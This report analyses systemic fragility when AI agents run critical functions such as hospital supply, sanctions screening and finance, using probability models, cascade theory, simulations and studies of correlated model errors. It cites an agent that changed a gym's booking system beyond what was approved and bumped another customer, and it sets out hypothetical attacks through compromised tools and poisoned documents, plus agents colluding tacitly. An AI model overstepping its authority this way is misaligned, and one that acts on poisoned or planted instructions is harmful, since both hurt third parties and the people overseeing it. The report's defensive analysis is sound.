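# AI agents in critical functions: systemic fragility and how governments assess it

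## What AI agents do in critical functions and when dependence on them becomes systemic

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and taking actions, with some independence from its user. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to respond to text with text. Companies and public bodies now use agents in supply chains, the defence of computer networks and regulatory compliance. Some of this work is part of critical functions, which are services whose interruption would seriously harm the public, the economy or national security. Many of the agents run on the same few models, clouds and software components, so regulators and security agencies have begun to ask whether one fault could stop many organisations at once. They call the risk that many organisations, or a whole sector, fail together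 systemic risk.

Official accounts differ on how far agents have entered critical functions. The Australian Signals Directorate and five security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system, judged in November 2026 that agents still had a limited role in systemically important financial functions, as Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

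### One purchase order

Imagine a wholesaler, A, that supplies hospitals with infusion sets, the tubing through which a patient receives fluid from a drip. Three AI agents handle its restocking. The forecasting agent reads the warehouse records and the hospitals' recent orders, and calculates that stock will run out in 19 days. It sends a request for 40,000 sets to the buying agent, which collects quotes from four manufacturers, weighs price against delivery date and picks one overseas. The sanctions-checking agent then compares the manufacturer, its owners, its bank and the ship with government lists of people and companies it is illegal to trade with. It can clear the order, block it or refer it to a compliance officer. Once the order is cleared, the buying agent places it and pays.

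Each agent works in a loop. Software sends the model a goal, the relevant data and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool to use and the inputs for it. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. Some agents can also create sub-agents and assign them parts of the task.

Unlike older automation, an agent works out the steps itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. A manager at the wholesaler decides that stock must never fall below ten days' supply, and the agent works out which manufacturers to approach and what to do when a quote arrives late.

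### The layers beneath the agents

The order depends on several layers of technology, most of which the wholesaler does not own. Orchestration software starts each agent, carries requests from one to the next and retries steps that fail. Agents use programs called tools and connectors to reach the warehouse database, the manufacturers' ordering portals, the sanctions lists and the bank. An identity service confirms which agent is making a request and what it may do, typically by checking a secret key or token. Beneath these layers, the model runs in a cloud (rented data centres), which needs specialised chips and electricity. All these layers and the agents themselves make up an agent ecosystem. If one layer fails, the order stops unless the wholesaler has a fallback, which is a prepared alternative such as rule-based software or a clerk with a telephone.

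The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, drew a similar map for generative AI. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) has five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and user-facing applications. It has no separate layers for orchestration or identity, which matter more once software can act. It usefully adds training data, since two models from different developers may have learned the same mistakes from the same material. The Board found that chips were the most concentrated layer and that cloud services were also significantly concentrated, with high costs for users who want to switch.

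Now add a competitor, wholesaler B, which has made different purchasing decisions throughout.

| Layer | Wholesaler A | Wholesaler B | What they may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration software | Wrote its own, using an open-source library | Rents a procurement application | The library, if the application's maker also used it |
| Tools and connectors | Licenses sanctions data from a data company | Pays a screening service | The data company, if it also supplies the screening service |
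| Identity service | Rents one from a large provider | Rents one from the same provider | The provider, though neither firm knows the other's choice |
| Model | Buys access from the developer | Has never chosen a model; the application calls one | The model |
| Cloud | Uses Cloud One | Uses Cloud Two | Cloud One, where the developer runs the model |
| Chips and power | Leaves both to Cloud One | Leaves both to Cloud Two | A chip designer, perhaps a regional power grid |

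The two firms' supplier lists have little in common beyond a login provider. B's list shows a procurement application and Cloud Two, but B would still stop working if Cloud One went down. This is an indirect dependency, meaning reliance on a supplier's own suppliers, which the user may not know about. The Financial Stability Board gives chips as a real example. Some financial institutions buy them directly, but many more are exposed to them only through their cloud provider.

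B could ask its supplier for a list, but the supplier may not have a full one. Reed and colleagues point out that no single company in such a chain sees all of it. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when different companies' technologies are used together. Firms also often use pre-trained models without a formal agreement with the developer, so they may have no contract through which to ask.

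Large technology companies increasingly sell the cloud, the model and the application together, so one supplier accounts for three rows of the table. Developers also publish open-weight models, which reduce this dependence because a firm can download them and run them on its own machines. A wholesaler that does so no longer depends on the developer's servers or any cloud provider. But it is still exposed to the model's flaws, as is every other firm that downloaded the same model.

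### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this subject often run together four conditions that call for different evidence and different remedies.

Concentration is the degree to which many organisations rely on few suppliers. It is high when, for example, nine of a country's ten hospital wholesalers use agents that call the same model, even if that model has worked every day so far.

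In a correlated failure, several systems fail at the same time because they share a cause. For example, after a developer updates a model, the sanctions-checking agents at all nine wholesalers that use it could immediately start misreading a common spelling of Turkish company names and blocking lawful orders.

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one system to the next through the links between them. For example, A's forecasting agent misplaces a decimal point, so its buying agent orders 400,000 sets. The order uses up the manufacturer's stock, and the manufacturer cancels its deliveries to B.

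Substitutability is how quickly and fully a user can replace a supplier that fails. Dependence on a supplier becomes a problem when substitutability is low. For example, if a model goes offline, a user might be able to buy a rival model within the hour but need six weeks to test its agents on it.

Any of these can occur without the others. Concentration describes the structure of a market and does not itself cause failures, and a dominant supplier may be unusually reliable. A fault at that supplier need not reach all its customers, because developers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes in an analysis of AI insurance. Correlated failure does not require a common supplier. Reed and colleagues expect agents from different firms to converge on similar strategies, without collusion, if their models are similar and learned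 from overlapping data. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats the failure of one widely used model and the synchronised failure of several models as separate levels of systemic risk.

A cascade of failures can happen entirely inside one organisation. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small orchestration flaw makes agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which downstream agents treat as correct. One of them picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the group. This cascade does not depend on how many other organisations use the same supplier.

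Insurers worry most about correlated failure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts it with a hurricane, which has an outside cause and a measurable strength, so insurers can spread and price the losses. A faulty change to a model, a newly disclosed vulnerability or a regulator's order to withdraw the model affects everyone using it at once, with no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues from probability calculations that adding more agents does not reduce the exposure if they all share a model. If a firm buys a second sanctions-checking agent to review the first and both call the same model, they may well pass the same bad order.

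Agents can also do collective damage without any of them malfunctioning. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* raised the possibility that trading firms with advanced AI strategies would take increasingly correlated positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify the shock. Something similar could happen with infusion sets if a factory burned down. The buying agents at A and B might read the same news report and each triple its order with the one manufacturer left, which would be prudent if only one of them did it.

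The Financial Stability Board assesses whether dependence is systemic by looking at how critical a service is, how concentrated its supply is and how easily users can replace it. The Board believes that none of these factors necessarily creates a systemic risk alone, but that their interaction during a service failure could.

### Critical functions and the authority to act

The Board's definition of a critical service covers only finance and is based on the service's importance to the firm. A service is critical if its failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal and regulatory obligations. The public's interest is slightly different, because a function can be critical to the public even when no single provider of it is. If A's agents fail and A goes bankrupt, hospitals may be barely affected, provided B can deliver.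 If both wholesalers lose their agents for a month, both may survive as businesses while wards run out of infusion sets.

Criticality also changes over time, so the Board advises reassessing it periodically. A two-day outage is a nuisance to a wholesaler with 19 days of stock. But good forecasting gives the wholesaler reason to hold less, and if it trusts its agents enough to cut its reserve to two days, the same outage becomes dangerous. A survey of suppliers would miss this change because the suppliers are still the same.

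Agents carry a further risk because, unlike advisory tools, they can commit their users to transactions. When a tool only recommends a manufacturer, a bad recommendation has no effect until a buyer accepts it. This gives the buyer a chance to notice the error, although Reed and colleagues warn that people may come to approve such suggestions without thinking. If an agent with authority to pay makes the same error, money is sent and goods are shipped, and reversing the transaction may require the other party's consent.

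In an Australian case from August 2026, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and in doing so removed another customer from a waiting list (GovTech Review, *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, 2026). The user had asked for the booking but had not explicitly approved the method, and the agent could not reverse what it had done. The stakes were trivial, but a hospital's buying agent would be making the same kind of mistake if it displaced another hospital's order.

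An agent's authority also makes it a target for attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent, again hypothetical, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews those permissions only at the start, and other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The agent's actions look legitimate in the logs, so the organisation detects the attack late. If the agent could only give advice, the same attacker could have made that advice misleading but could not have used the agent to alter contracts or approve payments.

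Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. Users pay for agents largely because they are fast, and waiting for approvals removes that advantage. In practice, firms give agents partial authority. In a recent British survey, only 2% of responding financial firms reported agents with broad autonomy. A wholesaler might let its buying agent spend up to £50,000 alone and send anything larger to a manager. This limits the damage from any one order, but does much less against an error that repeats across hundreds of small orders, or across all the wholesalers that share a model.

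### The case that agents add resilience

A serious counterargument is that agents improve the operational resilience of critical functions, meaning the ability to keep a service running through a disruption or restore it in time. The purchasing process that A's agents replace may have depended on one experienced buyer and a spreadsheet. If the overseas factory floods overnight, the agents can detect the missed shipment notice, find another manufacturer, clear it against the sanctions lists and place a new order before the purchasing staff wake up.

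Financial institutions already report benefits of this kind. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) records faster and more accurate identity checks on customers, a task similar to sanctions screening. In cyber defence, firms use AI to detect and respond to threats, find vulnerabilities and recover quickly from incidents such as ransomware attacks, according to *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, a summary of the same consultation by the law firm Linklaters. The Board adds that an institution that declines to adopt AI may be less able to monitor risks such as fraud. Relying on a large supplier can also help. The Board lists improved cyber and operational resilience among the benefits of well-resourced outside providers, and warns that a firm with too many providers may struggle to manage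 them.

These points deserve weight, although most of them concern AI in general and describe effects inside one institution. Faster rerouting helps A when A's factory floods. If every wholesaler loses the same model, there may be no working agent to do the rerouting, and after a few years of using agents there may be no experienced buyer either. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that concentration turns individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability. Each wholesaler that picks the best model on the market is choosing sensibly, and its own records will probably show fewer missed deliveries, but they would not show the risk of a rare failure that hits every wholesaler at once.

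The manual system was not necessarily safer. Clerks make errors every week, and they too depend on shared telephone networks, databases and the same power grid. A fair assessment has to weigh the failures that agents prevent against those they add, including both rare failures that hit many organisations at once and common ones confined to a single organisation. The evidence therefore needs to establish whether, and by how much, large, simultaneous failures become more likely or more harmful when organisations hand a critical function to agents that rely on shared suppliers, compared with the arrangements the agents replaced.

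## Models of simultaneous and spreading failure

Nobody has a long record of AI agents failing together, so researchers estimate the risk partly with models. Some are short probability calculations, and others simulate thousands of agents. The results depend heavily on assumptions about how failures start and spread.

### Sharing a supplier

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of losing their agents on any given day. If their systems are completely separate, an average of one firm is down per day, and five or more are down on about 0.3% of days. The chance that 50 are down at once is roughly 6 in 10^72.

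Suppose all 100 firms instead use the same supplier, which also fails on 1% of days. Each firm's risk is unchanged, and an average of one firm is still down per day. But all 100 firms now fail together, on three or four days a year.

With two suppliers that each serve 50 firms and fail independently on 1% of days, the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and the chance that both fail is 0.01², or 0.01%. If both suppliers run on one cloud that fails on 0.2% of days, all 100 firms lose their agents when the cloud fails, or when the cloud works but both suppliers fail. The chance of that is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0001, or 0.21%, about 21 times the chance without the shared cloud. A total failure would then happen about every 16 months instead of once in 27 years.

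| Arrangement | Average number of firms down | Chance that at least 50 are down | Chance that all 100 are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One supplier | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two suppliers | 1 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two suppliers on one cloud | 1.2 | 2.19% | 0.21% |

Moving from one supplier to two makes total failure 100 times rarer but almost doubles the chance of losing half the firms. Which is safer depends on how many firms can fail before the function is disrupted. Two suppliers are much safer than one if half the wholesalers can keep every hospital stocked, but worse if wards run short as soon as 40 wholesalers stop.

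With ten equal suppliers on the same cloud, the chance of losing at least half the firms falls to 0.2%. Adding more suppliers cannot lower it further, because the cloud itself has a 0.2% chance of failing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* derives a similar lower limit for agents that share a model, which applies to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

The 21-fold increase comes entirely from the invented 0.2%. A cloud that failed on 0.02% of days would only triple the risk of total failure. The calculation also leaves out fallbacks, partial outages and the length of each outage. To use real numbers, an analyst would need to know which layers the suppliers share and how often they fail on the same day. Even a year without a total failure would be weak evidence of safety, because an event with a 0.21% daily chance has a 46% chance of not happening in a given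 year.

### Failures that spread

In one model of a cascade, each failed agent brings down R others on average. Starting from one failure, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5 the total is 2, and at R = 0.9 it is 10. The total becomes very sensitive to R as R approaches 1, so an analyst who knows only that R lies between 0.85 and 0.95 must allow for an expected total of anywhere from about 7 to 20 failures.

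Engineers use this calculation, known as a branching process, to study blackouts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) notes that it omits grid layout, power flow and operators' responses. Engineers therefore must validate it before using it to predict the number of outages. Validating it for AI agents would require records of which failure caused which, across companies that rarely see each other's logs.

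The 2014 paper also covers different kinds of failure that trigger each other, which matters for agents because they depend on much other software. If each failed agent brings down 0.5 other agents and 0.4 databases on average, and each failed database brings down 0.5 other databases and 0.4 agents, an analyst who looks only at agents would take R as 0.5 and expect two failures, while counting both kinds gives ten.

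When each failure causes an average of exactly one more, cascade sizes follow a power law, so there is no typical size and very large cascades are far more common than under a bell curve. Above that average, most cascades either die out early or spread across the system. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) discusses a conjecture that power grids move towards this critical point on their own, though it is unclear how. A wholesaler that cuts its reserve stock because its agents have been reliable would also be moving towards it.

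A constant R implies that the tenth failure does as much damage as the first. Threshold models drop that assumption. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person at 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the riot stops at one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so their average willingness to riot does not predict the outcome. Buying agents could behave similarly if each started hoarding infusion sets once enough competitors had.

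Granovetter's riot example exaggerates how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in the group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity. Language models' output usually varies somewhat from run to run, so replacing one agent may affect the outcome less than replacing one of Granovetter's rioters.

Everyone in the square can see everyone else, whereas a firm deals with only a few others. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a population in which each member has a limited number of neighbours and switches when a given fraction of them have switched. With a threshold of one quarter, a member with four neighbours switches after one of them does, but a member with ten needs three. A small shock can spread across the network only if the members that one neighbour can tip are linked in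 a large cluster.

Large cascades therefore need a moderate number of links. With too few, a shock cannot reach much of the network, and with too many, a single neighbour's failure has too little influence to make another node fail. Watts found that near the upper limit, almost all shocks die out, but a rare one spreads very widely despite looking no different at the start. A supervisor could see a system absorb a hundred small shocks and still have little warning of a large failure.

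Watts's rule suits suppliers that can replace one another. For example, a firm with four sources of sanctions data may cope with losing one. The rule suits the layers beneath an agent less well, because the agent needs all of them at once.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this stricter kind of dependence. Its example pairs each power station with one computer that controls it, and neither can work without the other. To keep working, each must also stay connected to the main cluster of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers fail too, which breaks the communication network into fragments. Computers outside the main fragment then fail, which shuts down their stations, and the process repeats until no more failures follow.

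For paired random networks with four links per member on average, their formula predicts complete collapse once about 39% of members have failed at random. A single network of the same kind keeps working until it has lost 75%. The paired networks also collapse abruptly, with about 31% of members still working just before the critical point and almost none just after it. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that the working part of an isolated network shrinks gradually.

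The two network models differ on the effect of hubs. Watts found that a network is less prone to large cascades when some members have many links and others few. Buldyrev and colleagues found that in paired networks this variety makes random failures more dangerous, because a well-connected hub may depend on a poorly connected partner. An official with a perfect map of the links between firms and suppliers would still need to know what happens at each end when a link breaks.

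Buldyrev and colleagues modelled mathematically generated networks without backups, although real power stations have manual controls and data centres have generators. A follow-up, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers partly interdependent networks. In agent ecosystems, dependence can also be one-way, since thousands of firms may rely on a single cloud that does not rely on any of them. The numerical thresholds therefore do not carry over, but abrupt collapse remains a risk wherever two systems depend on each other, as power grids and data centres may.

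### When everyone uses the better model

Sharing a model can do harm even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

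If two firms hire using the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on the same list, so one bad ranking can hurt both. If they use separate human evaluators, the second firm judges the candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this difference can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do best to adopt whatever its rival does, yet the firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

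The proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The harm arises when the algorithm is only moderately better than people, because a large enough gain in accuracy makes up for the lost independence.

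In the worked examples, the loss is small. With three candidates and one common pattern of errors, the two firms together do about 4% worse. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm affects results only through the algorithm's accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which firms do better by sharing.

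*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when every firm chooses its own best source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half the maximum possible. (The earlier paper was by Jon Kleinberg.) The bound holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as no candidate has negative value and each source is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If the sources are badly biased, the loss has no limit.

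The hiring model fits some of the work that agents do in critical functions. Two wholesalers whose agents rank manufacturers identically will compete for the same factory's output, and the second to arrive will take the next name on a list that may be wrong. Sanctions screening is different because one wholesaler can clear a manufacturer without preventing others from doing the same. A more accurate shared model reduces the average number of screening errors, but those that remain affect every user at once. Both papers measure average results, and neither uses data from real firms. A guarantee of half the best possible outcome would be of little use to a hospital that needs nearly all its deliveries.

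### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) combines shared models, common rules and spreading losses in one simulation, in which agents invest in shares for retail clients. Retail investing is not itself a critical function, but a sudden market-wide fall can damage institutions that perform one.

The simulated market contains 20 large American companies, with returns resampled from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022. Every agent forms a view of each share, adjusts its client's portfolio, runs an automated risk check and trades the same day. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a 15% loss. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves. The agents' trades move prices in proportion to the square root of the backlog of unabsorbed orders. In the main scenario,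 agents manage 5% of the market.

Kohli first calculated how similar the agents' views are. Part of each view is common to all models, part is specific to one model provider and part is specific to the client. The average correlation between two agents' views is

(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H]

where h is the client-specific share of the variation, ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers, and H measures concentration as the sum of the providers' squared market shares. Kohli set h at 0.4 and H at 0.66, based on chatbot use. The value of ρ, 0.48, comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, whose simulated markets contained real language models.

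These values give a correlation of 0.49. With many clients, the number of effectively independent investors is one divided by the correlation, so millions of clients act like about two independent investors. Splitting the market among countless small providers would lower the correlation only to 0.29, equivalent to 3.5 investors, because the models agree with each other. Ross and colleagues found that this agreement grows as models become more capable, so the minimum correlation may rise. The figure of two is uncertain because Kohli had no measurement of h. If views were 80% client-specific, the figure would be about six.

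Kohli's multiplier for forced selling has the same form as the cascade sum. If each price fall triggers automatic sales that push prices down by a further fraction κ of that fall, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times the original. At κ = 0.8, a 2% fall becomes 10%. κ rises with the agents' share of the market, the proportion of agents that follow loss-triggered rules, how strongly they react and how much each sale moves prices.

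In most of the simulations κ stayed small, because under the square-root rule each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. Leaving κ out did not make Kohli's loss forecasts noticeably worse. But these results depend on buyers staying in the market. When Kohli assumed buyers withdrew more sharply in volatile periods, one of the three simulated markets collapsed.

The main measure of damage is the five-day fall in the share index, caused by agents, that is exceeded in only 1% of periods. It rises from 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Agents do 1.5 to 1.9 times as much damage as a conventional automated adviser that has identical views and reviews each client monthly, though the margin of error is wide. Ordinary volatility barely changes, so a supervisor who monitored only volatility would miss these larger falls.

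Concentration among model providers did not increase these market-wide losses. When agents held strong views, the worst-case fall was 2.05% with fully independent views and 1.44% with a single provider. According to Kohli, this is because views mostly move money between shares. An agent that favours one company's shares sells another's to buy them, so agents with the same view crowd into the same shares without selling the market as a whole. Market-wide selling comes from the automated risk rules, which make many agents cut all their holdings at once.

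The evidence that concentration drives crowding is weaker than Kohli's summary suggests. Stronger views increased the price distortions between companies by about a third. But replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced those distortions by only 5% when views were strong, and had no detectable effect in the main scenario. Making advice more personal reduced them by 10% to 15%.

Concentration mattered much more when one provider's model went wrong than when all of them did. Kohli fed a false, pessimistic reading of the news to a single provider's agents for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% when it was one of ten providers of equal size. When the false reading reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% however the agents were divided among them.

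Kohli then tested remedies on identical simulated markets. The table shows the change in the worst-case fall and clients' risk-adjusted annual return, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Remedy | Worst-case fall | Clients' return (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
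| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Cap on agents' trading when their total orders surge | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Spread trades, varied settings and cap together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Combining varied settings with slower trading reduced the worst-case fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Varied settings helped most against rules that respond to volatility, since every agent sees the same volatility on the same day. Slower trading helped most against rules that respond to losses, which otherwise make agents sell large holdings at once.

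Varied settings help in Kohli's market because a common signal reaches everyone, and variety stops them all from reacting on the same day. Watts found that more varied thresholds make a network more prone to large cascades, but in that model the shock starts with one member and can spread widely only through a chain of easily tipped neighbours, which varied thresholds make more likely. Regulators who want firms to set their agents differently would need to know which kind of shock they are guarding against.

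Without agents, the simulation reproduces the volatility and crash patterns of real shares reasonably well. The agents' behaviour can't be checked in the same way, because data on their combined trading do not yet exist at scale. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no simulated investor steps in to buy what they dump. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but did not deepen the low points of 2008 or 2022, so the results depend strongly on the speed of the crisis.

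Kohli's work does not show that concentration is harmless in other critical functions. None of the experiments takes a provider offline, which is the failure in the 100-firm example. Hospital wholesalers also have no equivalent of selling one share to buy another, because if an agent stops ordering infusion sets, no other order makes up for it.

### Mapping risks without probabilities

Every calculation so far requires the modeller to know in advance how one failure leads to another. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), tried to identify those routes. They work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and their framework for critical infrastructure has five "risk dynamics":

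- Capability emergence covers the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders.
- Infiltration pathways are the data, models and suppliers through which an attacker can get in.
- Cross-system propagation is the spread of failures through shared models, data and automated decisions.
- Control authority concerns who actually controls the outcome, and whether people can intervene in time.
- Response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover.

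The main example is an electricity transmission company that uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and notices from suppliers. An attacker corrupts one of these sources. During a busy period, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action changes protection settings or assumptions about power supply, which strains neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same false information, and confusion over whether the supplier or the grid company is responsible slows the recovery.

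A conventional security analysis would label this data poisoning or a supply-chain attack. Thapa and colleagues argue that these labels describe how the attack gets in but not why the damage spreads. Their approach suggests more ways to interrupt it, such as checking where documents come from, limiting what the assistant may do, mapping dependent systems and having a fallback procedure.

The framework cannot show how likely such failures are, because Thapa and colleagues built it by sorting existing literature under 50 questions, and the grid incident is hypothetical. The incident requires at least four events in sequence: a corrupted source, a dangerous recommendation, an operator who accepts it and a fault that spreads. If each had a one-in-ten chance once the previous one had happened, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. If each had an even chance, one in 16 would. Grid companies could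 narrow that range by inserting false documents in training exercises and recording how often operators act on the resulting advice.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, classifies a narrower set of risks, which arise when several agents interact and which nobody could deduce by studying one agent alone. It combines a review of earlier work with two invented scenarios. In one, trading agents in a smart electricity grid herd and make prices volatile, collude without an explicit agreement, produce chaotic prices or develop their own ways of communicating. In the other, interacting agents in a welfare system end up scoring citizens implicitly.

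A plain cloud outage falls outside this classification because it requires no interaction between agents. The chaotic prices come from agents that differ from one another, so variety is not always safer. Like the CSIRO framework, the scenarios show that a mechanism is conceivable but not how often it occurs. Herding is one of the easier patterns to test, because researchers can put language-model agents in a simulated market and count how often they make the same trade.

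## Experiments on groups of AI agents

The calculations above had to rely on assumptions about how often AI systems fail together and how easily a failure spreads. Researchers can measure both on a small scale by giving many models the same questions, planting errors in teams of agents, or letting agents trade with each other.

### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. With four options per question, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. In one set of 14,042 questions, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time. In another set, where most questions had ten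 options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Choosing models from different developers did little to remove the overlap. In the first set, pairs from the same developer shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average shared them about 14 points more often. In the second set, a shared developer added 7 points and high accuracy about 5. More accurate models make fewer mistakes in total, but their mistakes are more alike.

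Kim's team also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because some applicants were probably poorly suited to the job, and good models should agree about them. Still, if one buying agent wrongly ranks a manufacturer of infusion sets low, most other agents may do the same.

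Measuring how often two models agree on wrong answers does not show how often both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

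Kohli converted this overlap into a number of independent votes, using the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.39, nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. As with the simulated investors, the ceiling is one divided by the correlation, here about 2.6. Two other sets of sentences gave 2.4 and 2.5, while human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three sets. The test deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible readings.

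A correlation of 0.39 between agents' errors would badly weaken a second check. Suppose two sanctions-checking agents each misjudge 10% of difficult orders. If their errors were independent, they would misjudge the same order 1% of the time, and the second agent would miss one in ten of the first agent's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.39, they would misjudge the same order 4.5% of the time, and the second agent would miss almost half of the first agent's mistakes.

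Later studies found similar or stronger overlap in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast the answers to 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated quantities. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the most relevant study to compliance, covers 15 models. When several of them got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A compliance officer who consulted a few of them could easily mistake a shared error for the correct answer.

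In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran the broadest test on recent models, covering 67 from 21 developers. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in June 2026. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen's predictions of this figure, based on how often each pair of models failed together, were only 2.1% to 2.6%, depending on the statistical method.

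Comparing models in pairs can mislead in this way because pairwise results do not determine what happens in a larger group. For example, three models might answer the same four questions. In one case, each model fails a different one of the first three questions, and all three fail the fourth. In another, each pair of models fails a different one of the first three questions, and all three answer the fourth correctly. In both cases, each model fails two questions and each pair shares one failure, but only in the first case do all three models fail the same question. A regulator who compared the models only in pairs could not tell the two cases apart.

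Chen's explanation is that every model fails the same small share of questions, much as the shared cloud could stop all 100 firms however many suppliers ran on it. If that share is 5% and each model independently fails 20% of the other questions, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions and five models all fail on 5.03%, and adding more models cannot bring the figure below 5%.

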